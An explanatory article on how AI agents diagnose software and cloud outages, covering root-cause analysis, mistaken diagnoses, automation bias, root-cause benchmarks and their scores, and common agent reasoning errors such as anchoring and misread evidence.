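# When AI agents advise people to fix the wrong problem: mistaken diagnoses and the actions they lead to

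## From evidence to action: how an AI diagnosis leads to a human repair

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps, running a search or a command, reading the result and then choosing the next step. Companies use agents to find out why a website has stopped working, why a program crashes, or whether a security alert points to a real break-in. Doctors and patients give similar systems symptoms and test results. In each case, the system gives an explanation of the problem, usually with advice on what to do about it.

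A wrong diagnosis starts to do damage when someone acts on it. An engineer replaces a part that worked, or a patient takes a drug for an illness she does not have, and the real problem continues. This happened before AI, and medicine already had the term "diagnostic error", which the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate it to the patient. Agents change who examines the evidence. An agent may read thousands of log lines in a minute, while the person who has to decide reads a half-page summary.

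### Symptoms, causes and diagnoses

A symptom is the trouble people notice, such as a slow web page or a fever. The root cause is the fault that led to it. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large online services, defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the same event won't happen again in the same way. One incident can have several root causes. In the chapter's example, software crashed on bad input, nobody had properly tested the script that produced the input, and too much of the process ran by hand. Each of those needs repair. Whether something counts as a symptom also depends on a person's role. Slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer who maintains the database, but a cause to the engineer whose website is waiting for the data.

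Root-cause analysis means tracing symptoms back to their underlying cause. A diagnosis is a claim about what is causing a problem in a machine or a patient. Remediation is the action someone takes to remove the problem or limit its damage. Triage, which comes before most of these steps, means deciding how urgent a problem is and who should handle it.

The distinction that matters most here is between observation and inference. An observation is something the agent read or measured, such as a log line, a query result or a blood test value. An inference is a conclusion the agent drew from observations, and it may be wrong even when all of them are right. In software, most observations come from telemetry: the logs, metrics and request traces that a running system records about itself. (A metric is a number followed over time, such as how busy a processor is; a trace follows one request from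 machine to machine.)

### A slow checkout page

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout page takes eight seconds to load on a Friday evening instead of one. Twelve servers work out prices, stock and delivery charges for the page, and a cache stores their answers for reuse. If a customer needs a delivery charge that the servers worked out a minute ago for someone else, it comes from the cache and the servers don't have to calculate it again. On a normal evening, the cache supplies 90 of every 100 answers and the servers calculate the other 10.

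That afternoon the shop's developers released a new version of the software with a setting that stops the cache from discarding old answers. By six o'clock the cache is full of answers nobody needs any more and has no room for new ones, so the servers have to calculate nearly every answer. That is almost ten times as many as before, although the shop has no more customers than usual. The servers' processors run close to the limit, requests queue up and the page slows down.

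An agent investigates and reports to the engineer on duty. The table follows the case from the first reading to the result and labels each statement as an observation or an inference.

| Stage | Statement | Kind | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gathers observations | The page takes eight seconds to load. | Observation | Yes |
| | The servers' processors are 97 per cent busy. | Observation | Yes |
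| The agent infers a cause | The servers lack capacity. | Inference | No |
| The agent reports the cause and recommends a fix | Six more servers will bring the page back to normal. | Inference | No |
| The engineer accepts or checks the advice | The agent has found the cause. | Inference | No |
| The engineer acts | Eighteen servers are running. | Observation | Yes |
| The engineer sees a result | The page takes five seconds to load. | Observation | Yes |
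| | More servers helped, so capacity was the problem. | Inference | No |

Every observation in the table is accurate and every inference is false, but inferences aren't always false. "The failed cache is producing the load" would have been a correct inference, but nobody drew it because the agent never read the cache's figures.

People tend to get stuck at the last two rows. Five seconds is better than eight, so the fix appears to confirm the diagnosis. But the result could equally be evidence against the diagnosis, because 50% more servers should have fixed a modest shortage. Anchoring means settling on an early explanation and interpreting later evidence to fit it. An engineer who has anchored on capacity will take the five seconds as a reason to order another six machines.

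On a larger job, the agent may hand parts of the reading to subagents, separate AI instances that each take a piece of the task and report back. The main agent then works partly from their reports, so the engineer reads a report based partly on other reports.

The example is invented, but Alex Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic whose job is to keep the company's Claude models running, describes a similar mistake that Claude really made. Claude's servers store intermediate results from the prompts they process. When that cache fails, they have to process many prompts again, and the graphs show requests and errors rising together. In *Can Claude Fix Itself*, Palcuie says that whenever he asked Claude about such a graph, it answered that request volume had grown and the service needed more servers. He thinks a new colleague reading that answer would believe it at once. He corrected Claude six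 or seven times. He says a note in the agent's standing instructions can deal with this one pattern, but not with all the other situations in which it mistakes a correlation for a cause. This is one engineer's account of one recurring fault, so it doesn't include an error rate.

### The check that was missing

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another chapter of the handbook, describes fault-finding as repeated guessing and testing. Engineers use their observations and their knowledge of how the system works to list possible causes, then test them until they find the one responsible. The checkout agent reported its guess without testing it.

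It needed a discriminating test, a check whose result depends on which of the competing causes is true. In Google's example, an application cannot reach its database, either because the network has failed or because the database is refusing connections. If an engineer can connect with the application's own login details, the database is not refusing connections. In the shop, the engineer could compare the current number of customers and the share of answers that come from the cache with the figures from noon. If there are too many customers for the servers, the number of customers will be up and the cache's share about normal. If the cache has failed, the number of customers will be about the same and the cache's share will have fallen sharply. The comparison takes a minute or two. Other tests are slower or riskier, and whether one is worth running during an outage depends on how its likely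 benefit compares with the delay and risk.

Even this test needs some care. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns that an overloaded service often shows secondary symptoms that look like the root cause. In its example, overload weakens the cache, the reverse of what happened in the shop. Badly tuned memory management uses up processor time on the front-end servers. Requests take longer, pile up and fill the memory, which leaves less room for the cache. The smaller cache holds fewer answers, and the extra lookups overwhelm the machines behind it. A single snapshot of either system would show busy processors and a cache that supplies very little, so the engineer has to know which changed first to tell them apart.

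### Agents that advise and agents that act

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An advising agent performs the first two, recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out, whereas an agent that acts performs all four.

The same product can both advise people and act on its own advice. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes one called DevOps Agent. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes it as an adviser that examines metrics, logs, traces, code changes and past software releases, determines a root cause and proposes a plan. Elsewhere, AWS calls it AWS Ops Agent and says it also carries out actions, with a safety check before each one and a check afterwards that the issue is resolved. A person may still need to approve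 these actions. In an August 2026 trial described in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an operator had to approve each change before the agent could make it.

How well this kind of approval protects against mistakes depends on what the approver knows. Suppose the shop's engineer has read only the agent's report, in which the agent cites the load, blames capacity and asks for six servers. These parts fit together because the agent chose them to support its conclusion. The report does not include the flat customer numbers or the failed cache. The engineer can judge whether the argument is consistent but has no second source to check it against, and so approves the request without catching the agent's mistake.

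Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that if oversight only requires a person to approve or reject an output, someone who understands nothing about it can meet the requirement. He objects to approval of an output whose grounds nobody could retrieve, but accepts that a one-word "yes" can follow real thought, provided the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes a similar point about safety-critical work, where a record that a person accepted something does not by itself establish that it is correct.

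Human approval still catches some errors. An engineer who knows nothing about the cause can refuse to delete a database or reject sixty servers as too expensive. Approval is therefore better at stopping obviously dangerous actions than harmless-looking ones that address the wrong fault.

### What goes wrong when the cause is wrong

A mistaken diagnosis can do four kinds of harm, and often does more than one at a time.

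- The fix itself does damage. Had the agent wrongly blamed a cache that was working, the engineer might have restarted it. A restarted cache is empty, and until it fills again the servers have to do all the work. Google tells engineers to identify the source of a cascading failure before they restart servers, because a restart can amplify an outage that comes from an empty cache.
- People waste effort and money. The shop pays for six servers it does not need, and someone spends Friday evening setting them up.
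- The right fix comes late. Customers abandon their baskets in the meantime. In medicine the delay can be the main injury, and the National Academies note that a timely diagnosis may mean one within minutes or hours when the condition is urgent.
- The investigation ends too soon. Five seconds is bearable, the engineer closes the incident, and nobody looks at the cache. Clinicians call this premature closure, which *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes as a tendency to accept a diagnosis without sufficient information. A related habit, in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, is to stop searching once the first diagnosis is in hand and so miss any others. That is a poor habit with incidents that have several root causes.

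A wrong diagnosis may also do no harm. The National Academies point out that a patient's symptoms can clear up on their own despite a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can even lead to the right repair. Suppose the agent had blamed the checkout code in that afternoon's release. The engineer withdraws the release, which also removes the bad cache setting, and the shop recovers for good. But the shop's records now contain the wrong diagnosis, and the developers may spend a week rewriting working code, then release the cache setting again.

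A restart is more misleading. If the engineer restarts the shop's failed cache, it loses its useless old answers and takes a few slow minutes to load fresh ones. The page is then fast again, and an automatic check that the problem has gone away would pass. But the setting is still there, and the cache will be full again in a few hours.

People don't have to wait for a proven cause before they act. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should get the system working as well as it can before they look for the root cause, while preserving logs and other evidence for later. Mace (2019), in *Spotlight on Cloud*, uses the term "generic mitigations" for actions that first responders can take before they fully understand the root cause. The publisher O'Reilly compares this to putting a bucket under a leaking roof before looking for the hole.

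One of Google's own cases shows how to do this well, and it happens to involve a remedy similar to the one that misled the shop. A customer's application had become much slower. One early theory was that data store lookups were causing the delays, but engineers then noticed that requests that never touched the data store were slow too. With a public launch a week away and no explanation, they advised the customer to move to machines with more processing power. This reduced the delays to an acceptable level, but the engineers kept investigating and did not record the extra capacity as the solution. The cause turned out to be an old bug in the application's access controls. An automated security scanner had triggered it thousands of times, and each time the bug left a record that the application then had to check on every request.

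### How far to trust a diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two resulting errors: people act on incorrect advice, or they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The shop's engineer would make the first error by ordering six servers despite having a graph of flat customer numbers open on the next screen.

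Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often its claims prove true. An agent that makes a hundred diagnoses, each with 90 per cent confidence, is well calibrated if about ninety are right and overconfident if only sixty are. Measuring calibration requires many cases with known answers, so a reader cannot judge it from a single report.

Abstention means saying that the cause is undetermined instead of naming one. In the shop, the agent could have reported that the processors were nearly saturated, that it did not know why, and that it had not looked at the cache. Palcuie says his team uses a version of this when it has Claude draft reports after an incident. Claude is supposed to leave a "todo" for a human wherever it is not certain, and the report does not become official until people have resolved every one.

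## How often AI agents find the right cause

Researchers measure how often agents are right using benchmarks, which are sets of incidents whose causes they already know. In 2025 the best system on one well-known benchmark solved about one case in nine. By October 2026 the best system on another solved nearly nine in ten, but the two benchmarks require different things, so the figures can't be compared directly.

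### How a root-cause benchmark works

Researchers can collect records of real failures whose causes engineers have worked out, or they can break a test system on purpose, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They ran two sample web applications, a shop made of 11 small services and a train-ticket site made of 41, on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a group of computers. Then they introduced faults one at a time. Because Kubernetes repairs some faults by itself, they used an automatic check to see whether each one had produced symptoms. Of 800 planned faults, 46 failed the check and the other 754 became test cases.

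In one case, the shop's currency service receives no requests. Kubernetes sends requests only to running copies of a service that have every label listed in the routing rule. This rule lists two labels, and the running copies have only one of them.

For each case, Wang and colleagues ran twelve diagnostic tools in advance and saved the output. Among other things, the tools list running programs, fetch logs, test connections and show source code. Every agent can therefore investigate the same incident in its own way. Each agent started with a description of the symptom and a list of permitted answers, and in the main tests it had 20 steps. It then had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault, and it scored nothing if it got only one right.

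Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had seen enough evidence to justify its answer. In the currency case, the agent must see that no copies are receiving requests. It must also see the rule and the labels, either by reading a configuration file that contains both or by looking them up separately. An agent that sees that no copies are receiving requests and looks up the rule, but never looks at the labels, may still give the right answer. It gets full credit for the first requirement and half for the second, so its evidence score is (1 + ½) / 2 = 0.75, and its evidence counts as incomplete.

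Other benchmarks do nearly every part of this differently. Some give the agent a folder of log files, and others let it query a running system. Wang and colleagues put ORCA-Bench among those that use a running system. Staff of a company that sells diagnostic agents helped create this 2026 benchmark. The answer may be the name of a component, or a written explanation that someone has to compare with the engineers' own.

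### From OpenRCA to the scores of 2026

*OpenRCA*, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 335 failures from a telecoms system, a bank and an online marketplace. The best system at the time solved 11.34% of them.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of method on 90 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA. The first kind is a language model in a simple harness, a program that feeds the model data and carries out its commands but leaves the investigation to the model. Of the three harnesses tested, one sends the model a package of evidence in a single message, another lets it query the data, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes its own analysis programs. The second kind consists of five published agents whose designers fixed part of the investigation in advance, for example with standard procedures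 or a panel of specialist roles that vote. The third kind uses statistics and no language model.

Each method outputs a ranked list of suspected components, and its score is the share of cases in which the first component listed is correct. The table gives averages over two or three mid-priced models.

| Method | Right first answer |
|---|---|
| Codex (simple harness) | 77.2% |
| Agent that queries the data (simple harness) | 72.8% |
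| Single message (simple harness) | 65.3% |
| FoA, the best hand-built agent | 53.3% |
| mABC, the weakest hand-built agent | 15.6% |
| NSigma, the best statistical method | 38.9% |
| Random choice | 5.5% |

Stronger models did better. Codex averaged 68.9% with GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, and 87.0% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The best single result was 88.9%, from Sol with higher reasoning effort, which cost about 26 cents and took about four and a half minutes per case. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the most expensive models, such as Anthropic's Fable.

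Fourteen of the 90 cases come from OpenRCA, and Codex scored 65.5% on those. Bi and colleagues had screened the cases and asked only for the faulty component, whereas OpenRCA's own questions could also cover when the fault began and why. The rise from 11.34% therefore does not show that agents have become six times better. NSigma, a crude method that looks for the measurement that has risen furthest above its normal level, scored 57.1% on the same fourteen cases, so this test is much easier than the original. The agent that came with OpenRCA reached only 21.4% on them, even with 2026 models.

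One of the 90 cases shows how a fixed procedure can lead to the wrong component. In a fault like the one in the currency service, a routing rule matches no running copies of a shop's inventory service. The cart service cannot reach the inventory service and logs a stream of errors. The inventory service logs no errors, but its requests fall from about 1,450 a minute to none. All three simple harnesses, running on Luna, found the refused connections in the cart's logs and named the inventory service as the faulty component.

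FoA identified the cart service as the cause after selecting a general procedure with no step for reading logs. mABC also stopped at the cart, because it follows the calls that services receive and the inventory was no longer receiving any. NSigma looks for measurements that rise, so it ranked the inventory's falling request count 372nd out of 373. An engineer who acted on the diagnosis from FoA or mABC would have started repairing a cart service that worked.

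Bi and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the fixed steps cause the lower scores, because they did not remove the steps from any agent to see whether its accuracy improved. FoA was also at a disadvantage. Its designers meant it to receive an alert that names the type of fault, which Bi and colleagues withheld because it would have given the answer away. On the twelve cases from the same collection as the inventory fault, FoA scored higher than Codex, 72.2% to 66.7%.

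The weaker model was also erratic. Three identical runs of Codex with Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%, and it got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. The three runs with Sol scored between 86.7% and 87.8%. Someone who asks a weaker model the same question twice may therefore get two different causes, a warning they would miss if they asked only once.

### Right answers on incomplete evidence

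To repair a service, an engineer needs to know which service is faulty and what is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues tested for both, and the scores were lower. The eleven models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket site. The best scores were 78% on the shop, from GLM-5.1, and 68% on the ticket site, from GPT-5. Several of the models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

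On the shop, GPT-5 found the right component in 86% of cases but got both the component and the fault right in only 68%. In the 18% of cases where it got only the component right, an engineer following its diagnosis would look in the right place for the wrong problem. Models also made the opposite error on the ticket site, recognising the type of fault but naming the wrong component. Qwen3.5-Plus recognised the type of fault in 79% of cases there but named the right component in only 67%. The site's services share a database, and when it fails, the services that depend on it log the errors.

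The results are more uneven than the averages suggest. On the ticket site, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. In the hard cases, Wang and colleagues had overloaded processors or slowed down the network, and the best model solved 29% of them.

Many of the correct answers were based on incomplete evidence. GPT-5 named the right cause without having seen enough to establish it in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket-site cases, nearly half of all its correct answers. To check whether their list of acceptable evidence was too narrow, Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73 of them, the agent had seen a revealing error message and stopped without looking for the setting or resource behind it. In 22, it had guessed between causes that the evidence could not separate. In the other five, it had established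 the cause by a valid route that the list had missed.

In one of these cases, the shop's product catalogue had slowed from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent reported that someone had put an artificial delay in the code. This was correct, because the code contained an instruction to wait three seconds, but the agent had never opened the code. An experienced engineer might make the same guess and be right. But the agent would have given the same answer if the delay had come from somewhere else, and a reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether the delay was in the code.

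The opposite failure, gathering all the necessary evidence but still drawing the wrong conclusion, is rarer in strong models. GPT-5 did this in 3.9% of the shop cases, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B did it in 21.7%.

The harness matters here too, more for the completeness of evidence than for accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a basic loop and in Codex, with up to 50 tool calls each. On the ticket site, Codex raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 67%, and the share of investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81%. Records of past successful investigations helped less reliably. When three models were given three similar records, their average score rose from 70% to 79% on the shop but fell from 58% to 56% on the ticket site. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past case may lead the agent to the wrong one.

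### Incidents that really happened

When researchers introduce a fault deliberately, they know exactly what broke, and usually only one thing did. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) instead used real incidents in *CloudIR-Bench*, drawn from 950 reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, had a model summarize the rest, and asked eight language models for the likely cause and the right fix. The models had only the title and the summary, with no logs or tools.

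Free-text answers are hard to score. Tran and colleagues used automatic measures that compare an answer's wording with the engineers' explanation, and found that a wrong answer can score well. In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes incoming traffic. One model's answer gave the cause as a failure in the upload function, probably in a "backend service, API, or database". This was wrong, but the answer scored high because it described the symptom in much the same words as Google's engineers.

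Tran and colleagues therefore also checked by hand 375 answers from three of the models on 125 incidents. They judged 99 correct, or 26.4%, and only seven of those matched the engineers' explanation precisely. All three models are now old. The result is better evidence about guessing from a summary than about agents that can investigate, although people do ask chatbots about outages this way.

GPT-4.1 proposed a correct fix for 49 of the 125 incidents but a correct cause for only 34, so in at least 15 it recommended the right fix without identifying the correct cause. As with the slow checkout page, undoing the latest change can end an outage even when the diagnosis is wrong.

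Anthropic's internal test, CoBench, is closer to the real job. A model receives a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to diagnose a real problem that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic says that a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

The scores come from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on it, lists scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for a third model. Anthropic has not released the third model and first disclosed it in the August report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

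Even the unreleased model is 22 points short of Anthropic's bar. On AECI, a general measure of ability, it is only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. From the much larger gain on CoBench, thezvi guesses that Anthropic may have built the model for internal work of this kind. General ability is a poor guide to these scores.

Anthropic tested its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. Still, the company has little reason to make its problems look harder than they are. Its results suggest that agents do worse inside a real company than the 87% they scored on prepared cases, where they had a list of components to choose from.

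### Wrong answers and undetermined answers

None of these percentages measures the danger directly. If an agent scores 60%, the other 40% could all be confident mistakes or all be cases in which the agent said it did not know. A confident mistake is more dangerous because an engineer may act on it, while one who reads "undetermined" loses a few minutes and keeps looking. Bi and colleagues give both answers a zero, and Tran and colleagues count a refusal for lack of evidence as incorrect.

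Bi and colleagues ran mABC, the weakest hand-built agent in their comparison, with two models. Their published scores and counts of answered cases are enough to work out what happened to each of the 90 cases.

| mABC's result | With GPT-6 Luna | With Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right cause | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong cause | 37 | 67 |
| No cause named | 43 | 5 |
| Published score | 11.1% | 20.0% |
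| Share right when it named a cause | 21% | 21% |

The agent's published score is nearly twice as high with Haiku as with Luna. The whole difference comes from how often the agent named a cause, since the causes it named were right equally often with either model. With Luna, it declared the cause undetermined in 42 cases. With Haiku, it almost always named a cause, and gave eight more right causes and 30 more wrong ones than with Luna.

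Whether Haiku's extra right answers are worth its extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right cause scores 1 point, no answer scores 0, and a wrong cause loses *c* points. Luna's total is then 10 − 37*c* and Haiku's is 18 − 67*c*. The totals are equal when *c* is about 0.27, so Luna is the better choice if a wrong diagnosis does more than roughly a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. But both totals fall below zero at about the same point, so the engineers would then do better without mABC. A developer who chooses a model by the published score would pick Haiku whatever the value of *c*.

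The 42 undetermined answers don't show that Luna is cautious in general, because they all come from mABC. Many are for cases in collections with few or no request traces, the records mABC relies on. It answered "undetermined" on all five cases from LEMMA, which has no traces. Those answers were honest, but the causes could be found. Codex, which could read the other data, scored 96.7% on the same five cases. An "undetermined" answer may only mean that this agent, with these tools, did not find the cause.

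An agent can also score zero because it never finished. RCAgent, another of the hand-built agents, left 19 of the 90 cases unanswered with one model because it ran out of steps. Running out of steps is a fault in the agent, but "undetermined" may be the best answer available if the agent gives it after careful consideration.

In Tran and colleagues' hand check, the models had far less information than any agent with access to logs, but they declined to answer in only 16 of 375 cases and gave a wrong cause in 260.

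### Cases with too little evidence

Some researchers object that agents may score low because the benchmark's data are not enough for anyone to find the cause. To address this, Bi and colleagues first screened 542 cases from the public collections and rejected 194. In 56, about one in ten of those screened, neither an automatic check nor a language model acting as judge could find any evidence of the fault in the telemetry. In 69, the period that was supposed to show normal behaviour did not show only normal behaviour. In earlier studies that used such cases as published, an agent would have lost marks for correctly saying that the data were not enough to identify the cause.

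In three of the 90 cases that passed screening, the agents failed because of problems in the data. One faulty machine had no clear measurement, one fault left almost no trace, and in the third case an unrelated, unlabelled burst of activity appeared on another machine. The same objection applies to Tran and colleagues' incidents. Nothing in the summary of the file-attachment problem points to a load balancer, so a model could have named it only by luck or from memory of the published report.

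Poor test cases can also raise scores. In one of the collections, the researchers had only ever broken five services in each system, so an agent that knew this could pick one of the five at random and be right 20% of the time.

Excluding the unsolvable cases makes the test of whether an agent can find a cause fairer, but also less like an ordinary outage, where logs go missing and nobody has measured what broke. The 56 cases that Bi and colleagues rejected would be useful for a different test, in which the only correct answer is that the cause is undetermined.

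<!-- Note to the editor: ORCA-Bench's design details and results are left out. The research tools refused the paper as "not to be used", and whether the vendor's summary of it may be used instead is still your decision. -->

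## How an agent arrives at the wrong cause

An agent that names the wrong cause may have missed the evidence, misread it, or understood it and still drawn the wrong conclusion. All three errors get the same benchmark score. To tell them apart, someone has to read the record of each command the agent ran, the output, and what the agent wrote about it. In 2026, three research groups went through thousands of these records.

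### Three studies of failed investigations

To test models' reasoning separately from their ability to search through data, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, prepared a list of alerts for each fault and a map of which services call each other and which machines they run on. Six models that anyone can download, the largest with 104 billion parameters, worked through 48,000 simulated scenarios built from 300 fault cases in two applications. Each model suggested three causes, either immediately or after using simple lookup tools. GPT-5 then read 3,073 of the records and marked which of 16 kinds of reasoning failure each one contained.

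*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 runs of the agent that comes with OpenRCA, covering all of the benchmark's 335 failures with each of five models. In this agent, one model instance plans the investigation and another writes and runs the code that searches the data. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted what went wrong into 12 types of pitfall, and the researchers checked every classification.

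In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 investigations of faults in a train-ticket application, covering 500 incidents and ten combinations of agent and model. For each incident, they traced how the fault had spread from the faulty service to the visible symptom, so they could see where an agent left that path. They then sorted the errors in 154 wrong diagnoses by one agent, ThinkDepth.ai, into three categories: evidence the agent never gathered, evidence it misread, and reasoning that was not based on the evidence.

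One investigation can contain several errors, so the percentages from these studies overlap.

### Looking in too few places

In one incident at an online shop, a disk fault slowed a storage machine deep in the system. The only sign elsewhere was that some requests took far longer than usual. The agent Lu and colleagues were testing noticed an advertising service whose readings are always noisy, took it for the cause and never examined the storage machines.

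One of the most common errors is to skip a relevant component or measurement. Kim and colleagues found that the agent did this in 63.9% of runs, although its instructions listed the candidates. For example, it might look only at processor figures and never check the network. In 26.9% of runs it relied on a single kind of telemetry, usually metrics, when logs and request traces were also available.

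Other agents come close to the real cause but miss it. The 2026 paper *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* reports on 100 failures by a simple agent. In 57 of them, the agent ended its investigation before it reached the real cause. In the other 43, it had seen evidence of the real cause but ranked that cause below another one (35 cases) or left it out (8 cases).

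Longer investigations and more data don't reliably help an agent find the right cause. With the model Qwen 3.5-Plus, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 43 rounds of queries when it was right and 51 when it was wrong. Riddell and colleagues withheld one kind of alert at a time and found that models usually did slightly better without the alerts from request traces. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on which service had called which and paid less attention to other connections, such as a shared machine. Withholding the alerts from metrics, however, made the models worse at locating the fault.

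### Queries that return misleading evidence

An agent can mistake a failure it caused for a symptom of the outage it is investigating. For example, it may test the connection to a service on the wrong port (the numbered address where a program listens) and use the failed connection to support a diagnosis, even though the service may have been working all along. Wang and colleagues found this error when they read failed runs on their benchmark. It is hard to spot in a finished report because the connection really did fail.

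A query can also be correct except for the time period it covers. In 23.3% of Kim and colleagues' runs, the agent looked at the wrong period, mainly because of mismatched time zones in the OpenRCA data. An agent that searches the hour before an outage may find a healthy system.

The risk grows when one model instance writes the query and another interprets the answer. In OpenRCA's agent, the planner sees only a summary of what the instance writing the code found. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, the code addressed a different question from the planner's in about a quarter of steps, and the planner could not detect this. Kim and colleagues changed the agent so that the planner also received the code and its full output, including error messages. Communication failures became less common with all four models tested, by up to 15 percentage points. The effect on the diagnoses was small. On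 a set of bank failures, GPT-5 mini went from no fully correct answers to two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from one to three.

When a query returns nothing, an agent may wrongly give up on that source of data or conclude that all is well. A service that has crashed completely writes no error messages, so its log can look cleaner than those of the services that depend on it. Lu and colleagues found that in 46 of the 104 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen, the agent had taken silence, flat readings or missing data as a sign of health.

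### Sound data, wrong reading

An agent may run the right query on good data and still misinterpret the results. This was the most common pitfall in Kim and colleagues' study, occurring in 71.2% of runs. The agent's explanation was coherent, but the figures did not support it.

Riddell and colleagues give a simple example in their instructions to GPT-5. An alert reports that a program's memory use is unusually low, and the model concludes that it is too high. Anyone who looks at the alert can see this mistake, but other mistakes take some knowledge of the system to spot. When one service calls another and waits for a reply, the delay appears in the records of both. An agent that confuses the two sides of the call will blame the service that is waiting. Lu and colleagues classify this confusion as misread semantics, the most common misreading in their study.

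A related mistake is to blame the component that reported the problem. For example, a website's log records an error in a downstream service, and the agent names the website as the root cause.

Sometimes an agent reads the evidence correctly, lists the right cause and then rejects it. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, describe an OpenRCA incident in which a network delay affected a shop's cart service. Their GPT-5.2 agent measured response times about 21 times normal and listed the cart service as a candidate, with the exact start time. It then dismissed the cart as "mostly symptom" because it saw no sign that the service lacked a resource such as memory, and chose a machine with larger anomalies.

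An engineer could probably have avoided this mistake with the same data. In 69 of the 70 incidents that Gopal and Krishnan checked, the evidence they had extracted for the agent included abnormal readings from the faulty component. Healthy components can have abnormal readings too, so the evidence may not always have been enough to identify the cause.

### Settling on the first or loudest anomaly

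Many of these errors do more damage because the agent has already settled on a cause. In 39.9% of Kim and colleagues' runs, the agent treated the first anomaly it found as the root cause and traced it no further. In 18.6%, it accepted a finding without checking it against another source. The first anomaly is often just the most noticeable one. Wang and colleagues saw agents focus on error messages from a website's front end, or on a prominent processor alert, and blame the component with the most obvious symptoms.

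Once an agent has anchored on a cause, contrary evidence may not change its diagnosis. In another of Riddell and colleagues' examples, a model concludes that a cache is discarding data it should keep. A later check shows that the cache is normal, but the model's final answer still gives the cache as the cause.

Riddell and colleagues also compared how often the models were right with and without each kind of failure. Four kinds were the clearest warnings of a wrong answer:

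- anchoring on one explanation
- failing to revise a claim after evidence against it
- choosing which alerts to follow for no good reason
- repeating the same plan or reasoning without progress

When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely than when it was absent.

Repetition and wrong answers are correlated, but a hard incident could cause both. GPT-5 was also given the correct cause when it marked the records. It was instructed not to mark a failure just because the diagnosis was wrong, but a reasonable guess can look like a fixation once the answer is known. Two other failures, weak evidence and blaming the component that reported a symptom, seemed to go with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to name three causes, since a model could get the first one right and then add a bad one to fill the list.

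### A lost cache that looks like a rush of users

At a software conference in London on 17 March 2026, Palcuie described how Claude kept mistaking a failed cache for a shortage of servers, much as the agent did with the slow checkout page. He also explained why the graphs are easy to misread.

When someone sends Claude a prompt, the servers process all of it in one pass, called prefill. For each token (a word or part of a word), they calculate two sets of numbers and keep them in a cache. These numbers don't change, so the servers can write the reply one token at a time without processing the prompt again. The cache can take up gigabytes, and Palcuie calls it fragile. When it fails, nobody has set aside the computing power to repeat the prefill for so many prompts.

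On his graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. A real rush of users could produce much the same graph, because new prompts also need prefill. In either case, the servers have more work than they can handle, and some requests fail. As in the shop, an engineer could tell the two causes apart by checking the number of users and the cache's share of the work, but the graph shows neither.

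Claude was right that requests had increased. But losing the cache had caused both the extra requests and the errors, and adding servers would not restore the cache. Palcuie says people make this kind of mistake too, for example when they see two lines on a graph move together and blame the latest release. An engineer who has been through this kind of outage before knows to check the cache.

Palcuie still turns to Claude before his own dashboards because he considers it "superhuman" at gathering evidence. It can query many sources at once, makes almost no mistakes in the query language, and doesn't get bored after 2,000 lines of logs. A colleague with two or three months on the team once used it to find the line of code behind a series of crashes before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

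Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve, when one of the Claude models began returning server errors. Claude traced the errors to a flaw in the code that handles images. That code had been running for weeks without trouble, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. They came from about 200 accounts, all of which had started sending them that night. These accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 with the same pattern of email address, most of which had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors, because this was fraud. He says that on his own he would have reported a bug to another team and done nothing more.

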